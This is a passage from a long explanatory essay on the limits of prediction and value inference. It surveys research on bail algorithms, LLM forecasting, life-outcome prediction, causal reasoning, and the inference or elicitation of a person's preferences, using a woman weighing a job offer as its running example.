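Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule a statistical rule. Suppose the rule predicts with 90 percent confidence that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, because he nearly always does. Somebody who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore the rule, because the broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep him at home, and the rule doesn't take it into account.

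Meehl thought that clinicians rarely have evidence as clear as a broken leg. More often they have a hunch that a patient is different, and if they override the equation on every hunch, they spoil more good predictions than they correct. People making private decisions are more likely to have clear evidence of an exception. The woman considering a job in a distant city knows things about herself that no dataset contains, such as her father's illness or a past quarrel with the man who would be her manager.

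Unlike Meehl's equations, an LLM can use such facts, but she has to mention them or it has to find them. A Reuters analysis, *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026), followed seven teams run on chatbots' instructions in a game where managers score points from real footballers' performances. After eight rounds the seven teams averaged 499 points. The average human manager had 502, and the top thousand averaged about 75 more than that. Daniel Groos, who built an open-source forecasting model for the game, said the hardest question was whether a footballer would play at all, or would be injured, rested or dropped.

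Bail decisions are a fairer test of the experts because judges, unlike the algorithm, meet the defendant. American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict whether defendants would return, based on their age, current charge and criminal record.

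Comparing the algorithm with the judges is difficult because the records cover only what released defendants did, not what jailed defendants would have done if released. Economists call this the selective-labels problem, where "labels" means outcomes. Suppose that judges jailed defendants who seemed unstable in court, and that the files did not record this instability. The released defendants would then be safer than jailed ones with identical files, and an algorithm that learned only from the released would underestimate the risk of releasing the rest. Dawes's admissions data had the same gap, since no professor rated the applicants whom the committee had turned away.

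Kleinberg and his colleagues avoided part of the problem by using differences between judges. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm pick which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. They knew how all of these defendants had behaved after release, so they could compare the results of the algorithm's choices with the stricter judges' results.

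In the researchers' simulations, replacing the judges' decisions with the algorithm's could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to come back. Kleinberg and colleagues also fitted a model to the judges' own decisions. The results suggested that judges were responding "to 'noise' as if it were signal", and that seeing defendants in person apparently made their decisions worse overall.

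The headline percentages come from a simulation rather than a real-world trial, and they rely partly on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. They also rest on an assumption about what judges are trying to achieve. A judge who releases a risky defendant because he has a small child may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more. The algorithm kept its advantage when the researchers tested several other aims, including fewer violent crimes and no increase in racial disparity, but they could test only aims they could measure.

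*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to reject. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seem to have used relevant information the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less to dramatic events.

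### Language models as forecasters

A rule for bail decisions needs thousands of similar past cases. One-off questions, such as whether a government will fall by June, have no such record, so until recently people had a clear advantage on them. LLMs have removed most of that advantage in about a year.

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports an earlier comparison using Brier scores. A Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while the superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that LLMs would catch up around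 late 2026.

AI systems may have caught up with superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's test, takes its questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and from prediction sites. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models.

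Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, largely alone, though they normally discuss questions and update their answers. The comparison therefore needs a statistical adjustment, which the institute itself says becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy the markets. When GPT-4.5 could see the market price, its forecasts correlated with that price at 0.994. Both objections are sound, although the company has an interest in the answer.

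A contest run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the first objection and reduces the second. Its ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives −0.26 for the following season, a difference far too small to show that either team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in spring.

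Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who created the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The humans who enter the cup are not necessarily the best in the world, and a system that wins one tournament may have been lucky. But together with the contests against professionals, these results make it hard to claim that forecasting world events needs a human mind.

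Speed helps with prediction. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says that people often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long. An LLM can do a week's research in half an hour, so it can look up how often similar things have happened and guess less. One company's system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Most people could not afford to hire superforecasters for a decision about a flat or a job.

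Ordinary questions about health and money are a different test, because an expert could look up many of the answers. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave three models from 2024 written descriptions of ten medical situations. The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time, but picked the right response, such as resting at home or calling an ambulance, only 56.3 percent of the time. Members of the public did considerably worse when they used the same models. In 2023 Paweł Niszczota and Sami Abbas found that GPT-4 scored 99 percent on a test of financial literacy, compared with 65 percent for its predecessor. Newer models probably do better on the medical questions, and they have little room to improve on the financial ones. But knowing how a mortgage works is not enough to predict whether a particular borrower will still have her job in three years.

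### Person and machine together

A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone. On average, however, they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, even though people sometimes know relevant facts that a machine lacks.

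In experiments that paired people with an AI, the pair tended to do better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. People who knew birds well could presumably tell when the AI was wrong, whereas people who could barely spot a fake review had no basis for deciding when to trust their own opinion. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between given options. Pairs tended to gain in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, though few experiments tested this.

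The experiments predate the current models, but a later trial with doctors fits the pattern. In late 2023, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Access to GPT-4 barely helped. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent for physicians who could consult it and 74 percent for those who used only their normal resources, even though GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group.

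This counts against always giving a person the last word on a prediction. As machines improve, more questions will become like the hotel reviews. The woman with the job offer would probably make a machine's estimate of the rent worse by adjusting it to fit her intuition. But she might greatly improve its estimate of how she will get on with her new manager, because she has met him. She needs to know when her own judgement will improve an estimate, and the bail judges' decisions show that people are often bad at that too.

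### Why individual lives are hard to predict

The Fragile Families Challenge, a large competition that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, asked for predictions about private people's lives, which none of the forecasting contests did. It used a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth, most of them born to unmarried parents. Researchers received data on 4,242 families up to the child's ninth year, with 12,942 variables on each. They had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family suffered material hardship, whether it faced eviction, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training. The organisers withheld some of the actual outcomes to score the predictions.

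They judged each entry by how far it improved on guessing the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is what happened in family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average in the data the teams could see. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. Among 160 teams, many using the latest machine-learning methods, the best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than when guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it is less than 3 percent smaller.

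A simple rule with four cues predicted nearly as well as the winning entries. Three of the cues described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was usually the same outcome measured at age nine. The entries' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so averaging them could not have helped much. The teams had found roughly all the predictive information in the data, but it could not account for most of what happened to the families.

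One could blame the data, since surveys miss a great deal. Ian Lundberg and colleagues investigated this by interviewing 40 of the families, and published the results in 2024. They chose some children whose grades the models had predicted well and some whose grades the models had got badly wrong. They then divided the prediction error into two parts. In symbols, with X for everything the model knows about a person, Y for the outcome and f for the trained model:

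E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

The last term is learning error, the distance between the trained model and the best possible use of X. Data on more families or a better method can reduce it. The term before it is the variation that remains among people who look identical in the data, which no method can reduce without new information about them. Some of the missing facts already exist when the prediction is made, such as the help of a neighbour whom no survey asks about. An LLM given the family's story might use those. Others are later events, such as a death or a chance meeting, which nobody can record in advance. Lundberg and his colleagues conclude that we should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

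Romantic attraction has been similarly hard to predict. Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel reported two speed-dating studies in 2017. Participants answered more than 100 questions about their traits and what they wanted in a partner, then went on four-minute dates with each other. A machine-learning model explained 4 to 18 percent of the variation in how much people liked others in general, and 7 to 27 percent in how much others liked them. It could not predict at all whether one particular person would like another more than those general tendencies implied, which is what someone looking for a partner wants to know.

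Couples who already know each other are easier to predict, up to a point. In 2020, Joel and colleagues combined data on 11,196 couples. People's answers about their relationship explained up to 45 percent of the variation in how happy they were with it at the time, but at most 18 percent of the variation in how happy they were when the studies ended. Whether a relationship would get better or worse was largely unpredictable. Like those answers, Dawes's rule about sex and arguments works because it describes a relationship the couple is already in.

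Larger datasets and newer methods have moved some of these limits. In 2024 Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a model built like an LLM but trained on sequences of jobs, incomes, addresses and diagnoses from Danish registers covering about six million people. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years. On a test group of whom about half had died, it was right about 78 percent of the time and beat existing methods by around 11 percent. But serious illness often leaves a record years before a death, while no comparable record exists of someone's future friends. The results from 2017 and 2020 also predate models that could read a person's messages or talk to her for hours. Such a model might find facts that the questionnaires missed, though it would still have no information about whom she will sit beside on her first day at work.

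### What would happen if she moved

Suppose a model had excellent data on people who had moved to the distant city for work. The woman could ask it what usually happens to people like her who move, but her decision depends only on what would happen to her if she moved, compared with what would happen if she stayed.

Some decisions need only a prediction, while others also require knowing what an action would change. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues illustrated this in 2015 with two people. One is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and a forecast is enough because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. The other is facing a drought and deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. She needs to know whether dancing causes rain, and she could not learn that from even a perfect forecast. A bail decision is close to the umbrella case, because a defendant in jail cannot skip court and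 only his behaviour after release is uncertain. Moving for a job is more like the rain dance, because the move is supposed to change what happens.

An invented example shows how badly a forecast can mislead. Suppose that the chance of having close friends two years from now depends on how outgoing a person is and on whether she moves:

| | If she moves | If she stays |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 70% | 80% |
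| Shy | 30% | 40% |

Suppose 80 percent of outgoing people and 40 percent of shy people have close friends if they stay where they are, and moving lowers both figures by ten percentage points. Outgoing people are keener to move, so suppose they make up 80 percent of those who move and 20 percent of those who stay. Then 62 percent of movers have close friends, compared with 48 percent of stayers. A model given only who had moved would predict both rates correctly, but anyone who took its forecasts as advice would wrongly conclude that moving helps people make friends. A shy woman who moved on that advice would expect a 62 percent chance of having close friends, when her actual chance would be 30 percent.

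The model could avoid the mistake if its data recorded how outgoing everyone was, along with every other trait that affects both moving and friendship, and it compared people who were alike in those traits. Adding more people to the data does not help if a trait was never recorded. The selective-labels problem in the bail records was similar, but this problem is worse because nobody ever observes both what happens when a person moves and what would have happened if the same person had stayed.

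LLM forecasters are not yet as good at predicting the effects of a decision as they are at ordinary forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates plain forecasts from conditional ones, which estimate how likely an outcome is if some event happens, and from causal ones, which estimate what difference the event makes to the outcome. According to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in the institute's tests about a year earlier. The systems have probably improved since, though the experts still thought them worse than the top superforecasters. A system could approach a causal forecast by making many conditional ones, changing one thing at a time. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has shown how well it works. The institute is now testing models on a strategy game, where researchers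 can reload a saved position, change one move and see what follows, which is impossible with real-life decisions.

An experiment can sometimes answer the causal question for a group. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who could not decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, to settle it by a coin toss on his website. In 2021 he published the results of more than 20,000 tosses. Among people facing important decisions, those whose toss came up in favour of a change were more likely to make one, and they reported being happier six months later. Because the result was random, outgoing people were no more likely to get it than shy ones. The participants were volunteers who were already undecided, many did not answer the later surveys, and they rated their own happiness. Still, this is better evidence about the effect of such changes than any forecast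 based on people who chose freely. It suggests that people who are torn are too cautious on average, which a machine could reasonably mention to the woman with the job offer, but it cannot show whether a change would be a mistake for her.

Some parts of her decision therefore warrant more trust in the machine than others. The salary is in the contract. Rents are easy to estimate from current listings, and her decision to move will not change them. How long the job will last is much less certain, and losing a job was among the outcomes the Fragile Families teams could barely predict. Jeffrey Hall, who studied people after a move, estimated in 2018 that it takes on average roughly 50 hours together to turn an acquaintance into a casual friend and more than 200 to make a close one. She can use that estimate to plan her evenings, but not to predict whether she will meet anyone she wants to spend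 200 hours with.

How much a better forecast would help her depends on how she values the outcomes. In the earlier example, the job had a 20 percent chance of going badly, which scored 0, her present life scored 6, and doing well with new friends scored 10. If x is the chance of that best outcome and she gives 7 to being successful but lonely, moving is worth 10x + 7(0.8 − x), which is more than 6 whenever x is above about 13 percent. Her estimate was 50 percent, so even a very rough forecast would do. If she gives loneliness with success a 2 instead, moving is worth 10x + 2(0.8 − x), which is more than 6 only when x is above 55 percent. An error of six points in the forecast could then reverse the decision, and that error would be about friendship, which the machine is least able to predict.

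## Inferring what a person values from data

Even with a perfect forecast, the woman with the job offer would still have to work out how much she minds being lonely. A machine might be able to do that for her too, and Harari's prediction that authority will pass to algorithms depends on machines having this ability. ArtsJournal's *In the Church of Big Data* (2016) quotes him as expecting advances in biology and computing to produce systems that know him better than he knows himself.

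Knowing someone could mean predicting what she will do or say, or working out what she values. Researchers have mostly tested systems on prediction, because they can compare a predicted answer with the real one.

### Predicting what a person will say

A study of Facebook users seems to support Harari. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, gave 86,220 volunteers a 100-question personality test, then had a program predict the results from what each volunteer had "liked" on the site. The program's predictions correlated 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for questionnaires that their Facebook friends filled in about them. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, only a spouse came close to the program's accuracy.

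*Toward Psychoinformatics* explains that squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is about 31 percent for the program and about 24 percent for the friends, so the program was more accurate than the friends but did not account for most of the differences among the volunteers. Because the volunteers' own answers were the standard, this comparison could not have shown that the program described them more accurately than they described themselves.

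In a part of the study that does bear on self-knowledge, the researchers used the personality scores to predict facts about the volunteers' lives, such as their health, political attitudes and use of drugs or alcohol. For some of these, the program's scores predicted better than the volunteers' own scores did. But a personality score is very different from a utility function. A program might correctly rate the woman as shy without being able to predict whether she would give up her three close friends for a pay rise.

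Newer research uses LLMs to build "digital twins", models that use a large amount of information about one person to answer new questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 people, based on their answers to over 500 questions. The twins were 71.72 percent accurate on further questions, which made them 87.67 percent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that such a ratio would reach 100 percent if a twin matched a person's answers as well as she does when she answers again later.

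That sounds impressive, but it does not show how much the personal information contributed. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to apply for a certain job. They compared the twins with models that had less information:

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
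|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. By this measure, twins given hundreds of a person's answers were barely more accurate than twins given only a few demographic facts. The extra answers did improve the correlation, which shows whether people who give higher answers also have twins who give higher answers.

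Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Digital twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both. Given all the personal data, they might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point out, but the two people are now in the right order. Having the right order would help a company choose which customers to approach, but it would be much less useful to someone trying to understand her own views.

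The twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they were imitating. They showed more factual knowledge and better reasoning about numbers, which could in principle help an adviser correct a person's mistakes while keeping her values. But the answers also misstated people's opinions, expressing more trust in other people and more approval of employers using algorithms to hire.

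Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did no better overall. Later models may do better, and richer data may help too. An earlier study built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. It reported that the twins matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues point out that the study's data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey.

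Suppose somebody did build a perfect twin of the woman with the job offer. It would predict what she was going to say, including anything she would say out of habit and later regret, and it would reproduce any mistake she was about to make.

### From behaviour to values

Preference inference tries to work out what a person values from how she behaves. A program records her choices, then calculates which values would have led to them, given an assumed rule for how she turns values into choices.

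To see how this works, suppose that only pay and friends matter to the woman, and that she scores each option out of ten on both. Staying scores 4 for pay and 9 for friends. Moving scores 9 for pay and 3 for friends. If w is the weight she puts on pay and 1 − w is the weight she puts on friends, then:

staying = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

moving = 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

The two are equal when w is 6/11, or about 0.55. She should move if her weight on pay is higher and stay if it is lower.

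A program that wants to find w could look at how she spends her evenings. Say she works late on 88 percent of the evenings when she could have seen her friends. The program also needs a rule for how she chooses. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the one that AI researchers use most often, Boltzmann rationality. It treats people as roughly rational with some random error, so that they usually pick what they value more and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large:

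P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here P(c) is the chance of choosing option c, U(c) is its expected utility, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she always chooses what she values more. To keep the example simple, let an evening at work be worth w to her and an evening with friends be worth 1 − w. The rule then gives:

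ln(share of late evenings / share of other evenings) = β(2w − 1)

With 88 percent of evenings late, the left side of the equation is about 2. If the program assumes that β is 5, it calculates that w is 0.7. Moving then scores 7.2 and staying scores 5.5, so the program recommends that she take the job.

But perhaps she doesn't choose those evenings freely. Messages arrive at six, she answers them, it is suddenly nine o'clock, and she goes home wishing she had left on time. If the habit adds a pull of strength h towards staying at her desk, the equation becomes:

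ln(share of late evenings / share of other evenings) = β(2w − 1) + h

Now a w of 0.3 with an h of 4 fits just as well. The right side is still 2, so she still works late on 88 percent of evenings. But at this weight staying scores 7.5 and moving scores 4.8, so the program should tell her to turn the job down.

Recording more evenings would give the program a more exact value for the 2, but would not help it divide the 2 between her values and her habit. Observing her on holiday might help, because if the habit only affects her at the office, what she does on holiday shows what she wants. But the program would have to assume that the habit is limited to the office, and that people on holiday act on their real priorities instead of setting them aside.

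### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person with two components. Her reward function R gives the value she puts on each action in each situation. Her planner p turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all her reasoning, habits and errors. Together they produce π, a complete list of what she does in every situation:

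p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer knows a person's policy π perfectly and can predict everything she will ever do. Every possible reward function R is still consistent with her behaviour, because for any R there is some planner that would turn it into π. She might value nothing and have a planner that produces the same behaviour regardless. She might be perfectly rational and want everything she does, including evenings she says she regrets, or perfectly irrational and always do the opposite of what she wants. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem for a machine either, because whatever it does on her behalf, there is some R for which its shortfall from the best result is at least half that of the worst possible plan.

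Nobody believes these stories about her. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor, which might be expected to rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them, as Legg and Hutter do for environments.

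By this standard, the silly explanations are among the simplest. Running p on R gives π, so any correct explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. A programmer who has that description needs only a few more lines to write "do this whatever the reward" or "the reward is 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else".

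A sensible explanation of someone's values and mistakes probably needs to be longer, because it has to specify how strong each of their biases is and when it applies. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Putting a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner turns a sensible explanation into its opposite. The woman then wants the reverse of what she seems to want but plans against getting it, so her behaviour is the same. The program is hardly any longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish her values from their opposites.

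Some of this is not fully proven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the paper gives only arguments that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones. But the reversed explanation is a problem in any language that can express a minus sign with little code.

Better technology would not help by itself, because the observer in the proof already predicts her perfectly. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that explains the paper, calls such sets of preferences "prediction-identical" because no data can distinguish between them. A machine could therefore correctly predict everything she will do without being able to determine what is good for her by her own standards.

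Harari might answer that future systems will look inside the brain as well as at behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider something similar in a poker example. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She matches his bet, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and is judging her chances by the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, believes from his confidence that he will win, and wants to flatter him by losing. An observer could tell these motives apart by seeing whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. But to see that in her brain, the observer would first have to know which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

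The problem can be solved by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some extra premise. People rely on such assumptions all the time. If the woman's friends see her arrive late, tired and apologetic, most of them will conclude that she works too much. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data. Their result therefore doesn't rule out machines that are good at inferring values, provided that somebody supplies the assumptions.

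### Watching more than one wants to

Social media companies already infer preferences on a huge scale. They record what people click on, reply to and watch, assume that people engage with what they want to see, and show them more of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, but she may also be hoping that he will move the bowl so that she stops eating them.

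Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, which they call system 1 and system 2. After each video there is a probability p that the impulsive side wants another one, and then the user watches it without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to go on. It gets an average value of v from each video until it has had enough, and q is the probability, after each video, that it is still interested. W is what the same amount of time would be worth to her elsewhere. If she opens the app at all, the expected number of videos T and her expected net benefit S are:

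E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the time when she is still getting something out of the videos, and the second covers the time when she has had enough but keeps watching.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the impulsive side never takes over, so p is 0. She watches five videos on average and gains 5. Then the company changes its selection, and her average session rises to eight videos. If the new videos hold her reflective interest for longer, with q at 0.875, she now gains 8. If they are merely harder to stop watching, with p at 0.75, she gains only 2. The company sees the same average session length either way.

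If the company keeps raising p, her sessions get longer until p reaches five sixths. At that point she watches ten videos and gains nothing. Any further increase makes her worse off for using the app, so she quits. A company that judged by the length of her sessions would have thought she was getting happier until she left.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy. Its mistake is to assume that people's behaviour shows what they want, which better evidence might correct. The company could ask people how long they had meant to stay, or suggest a break and see how many leave. If many do, their impulsive side was probably keeping them there. An app on the woman's phone could similarly ask her at six o'clock whether she had planned to work late. Kleinberg and his co-authors still have to make the normative assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the person's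 real ones.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter (now X) users: the first ten that the site's ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw them all in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

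Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the tweets in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set. The algorithm's political choices were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted, and a weak but not misleading guide for tweets in general.

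Following people's stated wishes had a drawback too. When Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline of the tweets that users said they wanted most, it contained less anger and hostility. But this was mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own political side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat survey answers as conclusive evidence of a person's values.

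### Asking instead of watching

A system that talks to people can ask what they value instead of guessing from how they spend their evenings. It can explain why the question matters, suggest an answer and let the person correct it. In the job example, one good question could reveal more about the woman's values than years of location data. Moving would gain her 5 points on pay and lose her 6 on friends. If she puts weight w on pay and 1 − w on friends, she needs (1 − w)/w points of pay to make up for each point lost on friends. She should therefore move if she needs less than five sixths of a point of pay for each point lost on friends, and stay if she needs more. If she says she needs about two, then w is about a third and she should stay. The system only has to find out whether her figure is above or below five sixths.

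Asking such questions is called preference elicitation, and decision analysts worked out methods for it long before LLMs. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a book on preferences and trade-offs between values, in 1976. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) draws on that tradition.

A simple version needs only written instructions to a model. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses one as a baseline. The model asks one question at a time and offers a few levels to choose from, such as a brief, moderate or detailed answer. It then writes a profile that scores each preference from 1 to 5 and records what the user said as evidence for each score. It leaves out anything about which she said she had no strong preference. Another assistant then uses the profile to help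 her with her task. The user could read the evidence in such a profile and dispute it, which is a practical advantage over a hidden score.

Researchers often test these systems on simulated users because real ones are expensive. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains a model to ask more useful questions, used GPT-4 to generate the conversations and acknowledges that eliciting preferences from real people could be different. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) also tested its method on people, in one task about food and another about images. Some participants played a role and others went by their own tastes. The improvements found with simulated users carried over.

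These results are encouraging for tastes that people can recognise on sight, such as which of two pictures they prefer. But the woman can't look at her life in the distant city and compare it with her present one, so she may give a confident but wrong answer about pay and friends.

Her answers are also a kind of behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, π includes everything she says, so a program has to assume that her answers are mostly sincere and well informed. As reasons for caution, they note that people describe their own values differently when the questions come in a different order, and that some people changed their minds about which choice in a puzzle was rational after psychologists argued with them. LLMs add another difficulty, since a model that tends to agree with its user may accept whichever reading she hints at.

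Still, it is much more reasonable to assume that people usually mean what they say than that they want everything they do. And a machine's data could help fill gaps in her self-knowledge. The machine might point out that she has cancelled on her friends nine times since June, which she had not noticed. She might reply that those weeks were exceptional, or realise that she has been neglecting people she cares about. The data would improve her judgement, and the machine would learn from her judgement how to interpret it.

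### Whether the weights are there to find

The discussion so far assumes that the woman has a definite w, even if it is hard to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question this assumption as part of a wider criticism of what they call the preferentist approach to AI. According to this approach, people roughly maximise a utility function, rationality means maximising expected utility, and an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences.

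One objection is that people's errors are systematic rather than random, so a rule like Boltzmann rationality will lead to wrong conclusions about what they value. Researchers could add known biases to the rule, but might leave out important ones. They could instead have a program learn the biases along with the preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a program can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

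Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often using concepts that both describe and evaluate. The woman might ask herself whether leaving would be disloyal or staying would be timid. The weight she gives to pay would then result from thinking about such questions, and if she had not thought about them yet, there might be no weight for a program to find. She may also be unable to put two values on one scale, and making the choice may change what she cares about.

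One alternative is to represent a person's values by a range instead of a single number. If the program can only place w between 0.4 and 0.7, staying wins by 7 to 5.4 at the lower end and moving wins by 7.2 to 5.5 at the upper end. The program should then report that her values don't consistently favour either option.

A defender of the standard approach could reply that a constructed preference is still a preference, and that a machine can learn it once the person has made up their mind. That seems right for many decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a utility function can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing the fastest route home is an easy example. But a machine that learns preferences this way does not make human judgement obsolete, because it has to wait for the person to weigh things up.

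Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of its role, as people expect a doctor or a teacher to do, rather than maximise a user's preferences, which change over time and from one situation to another. Such an assistant might tell the woman that her late evenings fit two opposite accounts of what she wants, and ask which is closer to the truth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate and agree on these standards. They present the idea as a direction for research, so nobody yet knows how well such an assistant would serve someone deciding whether to accept a job offer.

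## Whether greater intelligence finds better goals

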